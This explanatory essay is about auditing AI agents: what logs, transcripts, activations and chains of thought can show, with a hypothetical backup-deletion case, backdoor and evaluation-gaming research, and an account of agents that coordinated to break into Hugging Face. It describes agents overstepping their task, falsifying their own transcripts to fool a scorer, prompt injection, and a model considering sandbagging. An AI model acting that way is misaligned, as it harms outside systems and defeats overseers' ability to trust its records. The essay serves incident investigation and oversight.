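# Why logs alone do not explain an AI agent's behaviour, and what transparency tools add

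## What an audit of an AI agent tries to find out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and reading the results. Companies use agents to write software, run servers and answer customers, so an agent's mistakes affect working systems and somebody has to investigate them. The investigator usually starts with the logs, which are records of the agent's actions kept by the ordinary software around the model. Logs are often enough to establish the sequence of events, but they are much less useful for explaining why the agent acted as it did. Researchers study the reasons by questioning the model, rerunning the episode with one detail changed, or measuring the model's internal activity.

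The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a context from the instructions, the list of tools the agent may use, a description of the machine and the user's request. Software converts the context into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and the model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling step picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again. If the finished output asks for a tool call, such as a command to list a directory, the scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another tool call, sometimes after hundreds of calls. Codex sends the conversation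 history with every request, so the model gets all its information about earlier steps from the context.

This loop produces two kinds of record. An event log lists actions and system events, such as tool calls, file changes and network traffic. A transcript is the full text of the run, including the instructions, the tool calls and their results. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, if someone has kept it.

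An auditor can ask what happened, what in the model's computation led to it, and where the disposition or instruction behind it came from. People often use "why" for both of the last two questions. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) mostly address the first. Their auditor asks which action the agent took, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They cover policy-relevant actions and explicitly leave out "every latent model state". That scope is sensible for assigning liability, but if the audit traces responsibility to the agent and no further, the developer still doesn't know what to repair.

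Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that "only logs reveal how and why" an agent got its result. They are arguing against relying on pass-or-fail scores alone, and they are right that logs explain more. For example, a log can show that an agent fixed a bug by copying the patch from the project's history. The paper does not claim that logs are sufficient, and logs alone can't answer questions about the model's computation.

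### One log, seven explanations

Take an invented case. A company gives an agent access to its storage servers. The backup volume is nearly full, and on a Friday evening an administrator asks the agent to clear out whatever the company no longer needs so that the night's backup can run. The agent lists the volume, opens a file of maintenance notes, runs one delete command and reports that it has freed the space. On Monday the company finds that every backup is gone. The event log holds the request, the two reads, the delete command with its time, and the closing message. Nobody disputes what happened, and at least seven explanations fit:

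- The agent misread the request and took "no longer needs" to cover every existing backup.
- Training taught the model a shortcut. If its practice tasks counted as solved once disk usage fell below some threshold, deleting the largest files was a quick way to succeed.
- The model has a hidden objective, a stable tendency to bring about some outcome that it does not disclose. Here it might be a tendency to remove whatever would let people undo its changes.
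- Someone with authority ordered the deletion, in a standing instruction that the scaffold puts in the context but doesn't copy into the event log.
- The maintenance notes contained a planted sentence telling any agent that read them to empty the volume. This is prompt injection.
- Someone trained a backdoor into the model, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain server name.
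- Someone altered the scaffold, and the command that ran was not the command the model wrote.

Each explanation calls for a different repair. Clearer instructions would fix a misreading but not a backdoor. The explanations can also combine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts those causes into system factors (training data, learning method, system prompt, scaffold), contextual factors (the wording of the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or execute).

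Ezell and colleagues' case study of EchoLeak shows the limits of outside evidence. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant give away confidential data. Although the source of the instructions was known, the researchers could not determine why Copilot followed them. It may have failed to tell them from its user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway.

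### Why the log underdetermines the answer

If the company had kept the whole transcript, it could have shortened the list of explanations. If the maintenance notes contain no planted sentence and the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the top of the context) contains no standing order, two explanations are largely ruled out. The misreading, the trained shortcut, the hidden objective and the backdoor all remain possible, because each can produce the same actions in the same order. The chain of thought may support one of them, but it does not always reflect what drove the action.

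Two hypothetical models could leave the same log while following different rules. Model A deletes backups whenever a disk is nearly full and someone asks for space. Model B deletes backups whenever it has access to them and nobody is watching. All of these conditions held on that Friday evening, so the company could not tell from the log, however carefully it read it, which model it had. If the disk fills up again the following Tuesday and someone asks for space while an administrator is watching, only Model A will delete the backups.

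Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the point formally. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about what governs a model's behaviour, and let P_θ(D) be the probability that a model governed by θ produces the record D under some fixed set of tests. If P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every record the tests can yield, no rule that uses only those records can tell θ from θ′, and the two may still diverge on inputs outside the tests. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so he also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, to show that models can behave well under test and differently elsewhere. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied it. He makes no claim about how common such models are, and he does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless, since they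 put limits on behaviour within the conditions tested.

A much stronger result holds for classifiers, models that only sort inputs into categories. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer can add a hard-to-detect backdoor to any classifier. An outsider who can query both the clean and the backdoored version cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. A tester who obtains some triggering inputs still cannot construct a new one. For two simple families of model, they also proved that a complete description of the trained network does not reveal the backdoor. These proofs do not cover language models running as agents, but they show that even extensive testing can fail to expose a planted behaviour.

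Investigators rely on plausibility to choose between explanations, because finite evidence never establishes a single cause. An investigator of the missing backups should probably start with the ordinary explanations. But plausibility is a poor guide when someone may have deliberately made the behaviour look ordinary. An investigator of an AI agent can also run the same model again on the same input and measure its computation, which someone investigating a human error cannot do.

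### Tokens, weights and activations

Weights are numbers that the model learns during training and that stay fixed while it runs. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and the context as it processes each token. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for every token position.

Little of this appears in the text the model writes. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. If the same model has 32 layers and each produces a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, it computes 32 × 4,096 × 16 = 2,097,152 bits of activations for that token. That is about 126,000 times as much, counting only one vector per layer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a single vector of 2,560 numbers, with about 15 bits per token against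 about 40,960, a ratio near 2,700.

These figures, including the two million bits, measure storage capacity rather than the amount of hidden thought. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the capacity of a vector as d_eff × log₂B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of values a reader could tell apart in each. Setting d_eff to 4,096 and B to 2¹⁶, as the arithmetic above does, assumes that every coordinate is independent and every digit carries information. Measurements suggest otherwise. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), the estimated information in a given layer of Llama 3.2-1B rose as the preceding text got longer, then levelled off at a fixed value.

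*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that in a standard left-to-right model with fixed weights, the final vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different inputs give different activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from them. The activations therefore contain the model's working on the tokens, such as which continuations were close rivals before one was sampled, but no facts about the world that the tokens lacked. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes how, when the model commits to a word, the written trace loses whatever else the final vector represented. For the deleted backups, the log has only the command, and the lost information could include how close the model came to asking the administrator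 for confirmation.

### Recomputing activations from a transcript

The tokens and weights together determine the activations, so nobody needs to save them during the run. An investigator can recompute the activations almost exactly from the exact token sequence, the weights and the settings, but not from the log alone, however detailed it is.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a company that serves a model to customers is running the model it advertises. The checker feeds the prompt and the recorded output into the advertised model as one long input. The model processes all the positions in parallel, which is faster than generating the text was, and this yields the activations at every position.

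The word "almost" is there because computers round numbers when they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation users see to server load. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different outputs.

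Small numerical differences mainly affect regeneration, in which a model writes a run afresh. A tiny difference can change one early token, and everything after it then follows a different path. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents this after changes in batch size or in the number and version of the graphics processors. In recomputation, an investigator feeds in the recorded tokens, which keeps the model on the original path, so only the small numerical noise remains. The noise can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because the choice of sub-network can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. Software that keeps the order of additions constant removes the effect of server load on fixed hardware, and according to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving systems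 vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted it.

What has to survive the incident, then, is fairly specific.

| Keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact tokens, including the system prompt, tool definitions, unsummarised reasoning and tool results as the model received them | The activations at each position depend on every earlier token |
| The weights of the exact model version | Another version computes different activations from the same tokens |
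| Numerical precision, serving software and hardware | These determine the rounding |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and the random seed | With these an investigator can check which tokens the model would have picked |
| Scaffold code and its change log | These help show whether the command that ran was the one the model wrote |

An investigator can recompute activations without the random seed, because the record already contains the tokens. The seed helps the investigator check whether the model would have sampled those tokens. Using the seed, Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between the original run and the check. A delete command that the model would almost never have sampled under that seed would suggest that the software had been altered. Without the seed, the check is weaker, because matching activations show only that the text and activations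 are consistent, and anyone could produce that match by running a forged transcript through the real model.

Deployers often lack most of the items in the table. In Bolin's account of Codex, the server decides how to arrange the final prompt and supplies part of it. The customer's software receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block. When a conversation grows too long, the system replaces the earlier context with a shorter list that includes another encrypted item. For customers who have opted out of data storage, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Rebuilding a run would then presumably take both parties, and the customer would need to have saved the encrypted blocks. A company like the one with the missing backups could therefore have an excellent account of Friday evening and still be unable to recompute any of it.

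Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact model version and, where they are not sensitive, details such as temperature and seeds. They want developers to retain complete inputs and outputs for a default period, and note that Anthropic's default in 2025 was 30 days. They also want developers to give investigators access to the model's internals when an incident is severe enough.

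### What counts as an objective

To test for a hidden objective, an investigator needs a definition of "objective" with observable consequences. A workable one is a tendency to bring about some outcome even when incidental circumstances change. If the agent deleted the backups because it misread Friday's request, it should stop once investigators reword the request so that it plainly protects them. If it was following a trained shortcut for freeing disk space, and investigators add a large folder of temporary files that is easier to delete than the backups, it should delete those files instead. If the agent still deletes the backups in both cases, and in others like them, a tendency aimed at the backups themselves becomes the better explanation.

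Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square. They mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant change in performance. Reaching the goal square therefore looks like an objective under the working definition.

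They then added a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The behaviour alone does not show whether the agent had a second, weaker objective or a habit learned from text in which keys matter. Agents can also pursue a goal more or less persistently, and one that fails to reach a goal may have lacked the ability.

People disagree about whether language models have objectives in any richer sense. On one philosophical view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict the system's behaviour, as when people say a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm. Others require that the system represent the goal internally, and some add that a model trained to imitate human language will sound purposeful whether or not it has purposes. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) try to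 make the internal requirement testable. They define a goal as a functional state that forms before the action, allows different means of carrying it out, and lasts while the action is under way. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, they could read a signal for the next sub-task several tokens before the model began writing the code for it. When they transplanted the signal into a different programming language, it usually triggered the same operation.

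The same experiments suggest that the model repeatedly derives its goal from the task description and the progress visible in the context, rather than storing it. When the researchers changed what the model picked up from that description partway through, it switched to a different sub-task. They also report that models of this size do not reliably work around unexpected obstacles to reach a sub-goal, although doing so is a large part of what most people mean by having one. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) treats re-creating a goal from the latest prompt in this way as a failure of goal persistence.

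A tendency that the weights re-create in many different contexts is as dangerous to a company's backups as one stored in memory, so for an audit the sceptical conclusion is too quick. Re-creation does change where an investigator should look. If the agent kept deriving "empty the volume" from a sentence in the maintenance notes, deleting that sentence and running the model again should stop the agent from emptying the volume. A tendency that training put into the weights should generally survive the edit, unless it is a backdoor whose trigger was in the deleted sentence.

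## Records of actions: what logs show and where they fail

An investigator can rerun the agent with Friday's request reworded, or with a sentence deleted from the maintenance notes, only if somebody kept the request and the notes. Reruns, questioning and internal measurements all start from a record of the run, so gaps in that record limit all three.

### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues point out that people infer from a benchmark score that the agent has a certain ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent works safely. A pass rate alone is weak evidence for any of these. An agent may pass because it found the answers online, or fail because the scaffold lacked a tool. In one logged case, OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on purpose but then answered honestly, so its score did not show that it had considered doing so.

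Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their worked example. In it, a simulated customer asks an agent to change bookings, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If the agent succeeded in c of n tries, the estimate for that task is C(c,5)/C(n,5), where C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five tries from n. Eight successes in ten tries give 56/252, or about 22%, so inconsistency lowers the score sharply. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine tasks contradicted the written policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

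On average, agents passed 50 × 0.208 = 10.4 tasks in the original set and 25 × 0.40 = 10.0 in the corrected set, so they passed almost none of the flawed tasks. Some of the rise in the average comes from the researchers starting their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, since dropping such tasks raises any average. Still, they could not have learned from the scores alone whether those tasks were hard or broken. The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equal on pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy under pressure from a customer.

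Kirgis and colleagues argue that log reading would still be necessary with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. They also argue that outcomes aren't enough, because benchmarks are meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that depends on how it got its result. A practical objection to reading logs is that people can't do it at this scale, so they use language models, which need checking in turn. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is probably true for narrow questions, but much less so for an open-ended investigation like the one described below.

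Kirgis and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment. Someone who reads a thousand transcripts can learn that a behaviour often accompanies failure, but has to change something and rerun the agent to find out whether the behaviour causes the failure.

Nian and colleagues turn their auditor's five questions into five conditions for a log, and a log can meet any four and still fail the fifth.

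| Condition | Example of a log that fails it |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | It lists a database call but not the query or the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | It shows an email going out, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version |
| Policy checkability | It has no field for approvals, so nobody can tell whether the agent had permission |
| Responsibility attribution | It shows one agent's call to an outside service, but not that another agent had delegated the task |
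| Evidence integrity | Anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

A policy check under this framework can find that the agent complied, that it violated the policy, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the policy stays undecidable however many events the log holds.

The paper's evidence that current systems fall short is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, but these are security weaknesses, not measurements of missing logs. The paper also examines what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. One technique hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, and in groups of four to six agents it attributed 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent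 identifier, attribution fell to 21–24%, compared with 4% or less for other methods.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A large incident in July 2026 made all five conditions harder to meet. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, supposedly isolated from one another. The specified flaw can't be exploited in an estimated 30–40% of the programs, so many agents had an impossible task, and these agents tended to look for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. Some of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main actor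 was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

OpenAI had records, but no one understood them in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI finally learned that it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

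OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

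Few investigators of an AI incident have had this much material, and it still had serious holes.

### Where the record fell short

Some transcripts are missing segments. Sometimes an agent's container, the isolated environment where its commands ran, reverted to an earlier state, and the latest part of the transcript disappeared. The agent's context reverted too, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some of its messages. Other transcripts end too early. In the investigators' sample, three messages reached the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript ended.

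Wijk and colleagues estimated the loss by drawing 100 board messages at random and having a model search the transcripts for the action that created each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages and only the likely author for six. It could not trace the remaining one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

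Those estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 is small. One untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and 93 exact matches are compatible with a true rate of roughly 86% to 97%. The sample also came from the same board whose name OpenAI had searched for to select most of the transcripts. Both the sample and that search would have missed agents that communicated only elsewhere.

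The investigators nearly published with much less evidence. For their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and looked for their authors in the transcripts, they found three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%, and invited them back to work on a fuller set. They learned only on that third visit that some agents had successfully altered records of their own actions. The earlier drafts missed this, and could have done so even if all 285 transcripts were accurate.

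The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance after checking the date on its machine. If an agent saw time t_a and then, n steps later, time t_b, they estimated the time of the k-th step after t_a as t_a + (k/n)(t_b − t_a). They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times one at a time and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes.

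The largest error was about nine hours, and because known times tend to cluster, the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. Errors of that size matter when an investigator wants to know which agent influenced which. The analysis once dated an altered record to before the board existed, and the investigators think a misordered transcript or a wrong timestamp was probably the cause.

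Besides posting on the captured board, agents left notes in other parts of the same server and exchanged files through outside services, including Hugging Face's own datasets. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned traffic on that server. There is no comparable estimate for traffic outside the server, but investigators who scanned the transcripts had the impression that it was a small minority.

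An ordinary repair had destroyed older evidence. Agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI switched to a fresh installation on 6 July. The switch erased the messages agents had left on the server in June. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

Some agents altered their transcripts to show commands or results that differed from what had actually run. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. Their automated search missed some cases they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher. They can't rule out alterations good enough to leave no sign, but if there were any, they would have expected to see some moderately good attempts too.

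One possible explanation for the deleted backups was an altered scaffold. In this case, the agents themselves did something close to that. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI's version had no such scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool this imaginary scorer, not human readers, and they showed little interest in changing their written reasoning. Expecting to be graded gave these agents a reason to falsify their logs, which is a problem for anyone who grades agents by their logs.

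Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged just two million tokens, at three-quarters of a word per token, they would contain nearly two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This made the analyst an interested party, because about 5% of the agents in the incident had been running the same model.

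These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an agent with stolen credentials had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand, and they say the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

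### What the investigators established, and on what terms

Enough records survived to give a solid account of events. The investigators could follow the board from its first message on 8 July, through the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials on the 10th, to the main attack on the 11th. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined it. The board and the transcripts were separate records, so the investigators could use a message in one to confirm an action in the other. The transcripts also agree with Hugging Face's report of when it shut the agents out. One large gap is that the investigators do not know why many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment early on 12 July.

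The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published before the investigation, said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions. It also reported that Hugging Face's forensic analysis had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or other runs were for roughly 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

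Hugging Face could hardly have drawn that distinction from its own records, because an agent that downloads a private dataset leaves the same entry whether it is looking for the answers or for clues about the scorer. Almost all the evidence for motive comes from the chains of thought, so it can be no more reliable than they are.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans for repair. It also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had included collaboration with other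 agents, which might explain a good deal of the behaviour, but the investigators could not pursue this. The public has OpenAI's own account of the training's role. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

The investigators also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators therefore could not restart the model from a point in a transcript with one detail changed, which is the most direct way to test an explanation. According to The Decoder, METR had asked for this kind of access in such cases, along with complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data. In the July case, it got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts.

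OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text marks a removal. Their private version contained over 100 verbatim passages of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty into the public one. The others appear as paraphrases, and outside readers can't check their wording. OpenAI also removed details of how the model was trained and how the investigators measured the container resets.

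METR took no payment apart from the free credits. The investigators disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their findings. This disclosure is useful, and it is also a reason to want investigators whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

### Finding an incident among millions of transcripts

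Wijk and colleagues knew which incident they were looking for, but a company that wants to know whether anything similar has happened elsewhere has to search records in which nobody has noticed a problem.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, which it believed were all those in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan, which relied on AI agents to do the searching, missed another set in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026.

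The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (a little under 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is somewhat reassuring, but it is a weak test of the search. A search that caught each incident of this kind only half the time would still catch all four in one attempt out of 16. Because incidents are so rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If the reviewing model had wrongly flagged just one harmless transcript in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check. For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues recommend designing the search to avoid misses, since people can weed out false alarms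 by hand. That takes a lot of work at this scale, and no alarm threshold would have let the first scan find the fourth incident, which lay outside the material it covered.

### What a hash chain proves

Engineers have a standard defence against people who edit logs after the event. A hash function H turns any input into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. To chain a log, the software computes a hash for each entry e_i from the entry itself and the hash before it:

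h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

The chain starts from a fixed value h_0. In the case of the deleted backups, e_1 is the administrator's request, e_2 the reading of the notes, e_3 the delete command and e_4 the closing message. If someone later changes e_3 to a harmless command, h_3 no longer matches. h_4 depends on h_3, so it and every later value also fail to match. An auditor who recomputes the chain sees the mismatch immediately.

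An intruder who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain by recomputing every hash from the altered entry onwards, or by deleting the last few entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the intruder can't reach it, or sign the entries with a key the intruder doesn't have. Nian and colleagues rank logs by their protection against tampering, from none, through append-only logs and hash chains, to signed records that an outsider can verify.

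A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. Suppose the software wrote "list the backup folder" as e_3 when the delete command ran. It would compute h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) from the false text just as it would from a true one, and the auditor's recomputation would match because its only inputs are the recorded entries. The altered tool calls in July were false in this way. A hash chain would have proved to OpenAI only that nobody had changed those entries since they were recorded.

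A hash chain would have been more useful for detecting deletion. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents deleted or edited messages in a way that affected their copy, but they can't rule it out. With a chain and an outside copy of its latest hash, they could have checked. But the board was a channel OpenAI had never meant to exist, and companies don't build tamper-evident logs for channels they don't know about.

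To get entries that are true when written, a company needs a recorder that the agent can't interfere with, and preferably a second record kept by whoever receives the agent's actions. Nian and colleagues describe a recorder called Aegis that sits between the model's request and the tool, checks each call before it runs, and writes a signed and chained entry. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a poor reason to go without such records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But it records only the call that passes through it, so an agent that takes control of the systems beyond that point can still make something happen that differs from the recorded call.

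### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in certain regulated products. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

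These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act's logging rules will still leave large gaps. Article 12 does not require a system to keep its chain of thought, or to protect its logs with hash chains or signatures. It covers only high-risk systems, and an agent that tidies a company's storage servers would often not count as one. The Act also excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at that stage. The Next Web notes that Europe's separate rules on reporting incidents may not cover the model that did most of the work in that attack.

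## Written reasoning as evidence of what drove an action

During the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote in its chain of thought that breaking into outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." No event log could have supplied this passage, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes. If the text is accurate, the agent understood its instructions and carried on partly because other agents were doing the same. Kirgis and colleagues think reasoning text is especially important in log analysis because an intention often appears there before any action reflects it.

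Researchers measure two properties of written reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports the factors that produced the action. Monitorability is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour. Suppose the storage agent had written that it would delete the backups because the volume was nearly full and they were the largest files, but a sentence planted in the maintenance notes was the deciding factor. Anyone reading the reasoning as it was written on Friday evening could have stopped the command, so it would have been monitorable in that respect. It would also have been unfaithful, and would have misled the investigator about the cause on Monday.

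### Why models write their reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the part of the case for trusting a chain of thought that is based on how the models are built. The paper has 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several safety organisations.

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but results from the top layer can't return to the bottom unless the model writes a token and reads it back in. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it writes a token, but up to 60,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If a task needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to use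 its chain of thought as working memory.

This argument holds whether or not people can read the working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable by default, because models learn to write from human text and tend to keep using words the way people do. They also point out that a model could write down harmless-looking parts of its reasoning and omit the incriminating ones.

Models often reason in writing even when a task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, as distinct from a necessity. Deleting a folder takes so little computation that the storage agent didn't need to reason in writing first, so if it had written an honest explanation of its delete command, it would have done so out of propensity. Propensity is a weaker guarantee of written reasoning than necessity, because training can change it without making the model any worse at its tasks.

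Training also gives a reason to trust the reasoning more than the final answer. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the score depends only on the result, training doesn't directly push the reasoning to look acceptable. According to Korbak and colleagues, when models exploit a flawed test or obey a planted instruction, their reasoning often includes this. One of the paper's examples is "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A sentence like that in the storage agent's transcript would make prompt injection by far the most likely explanation.

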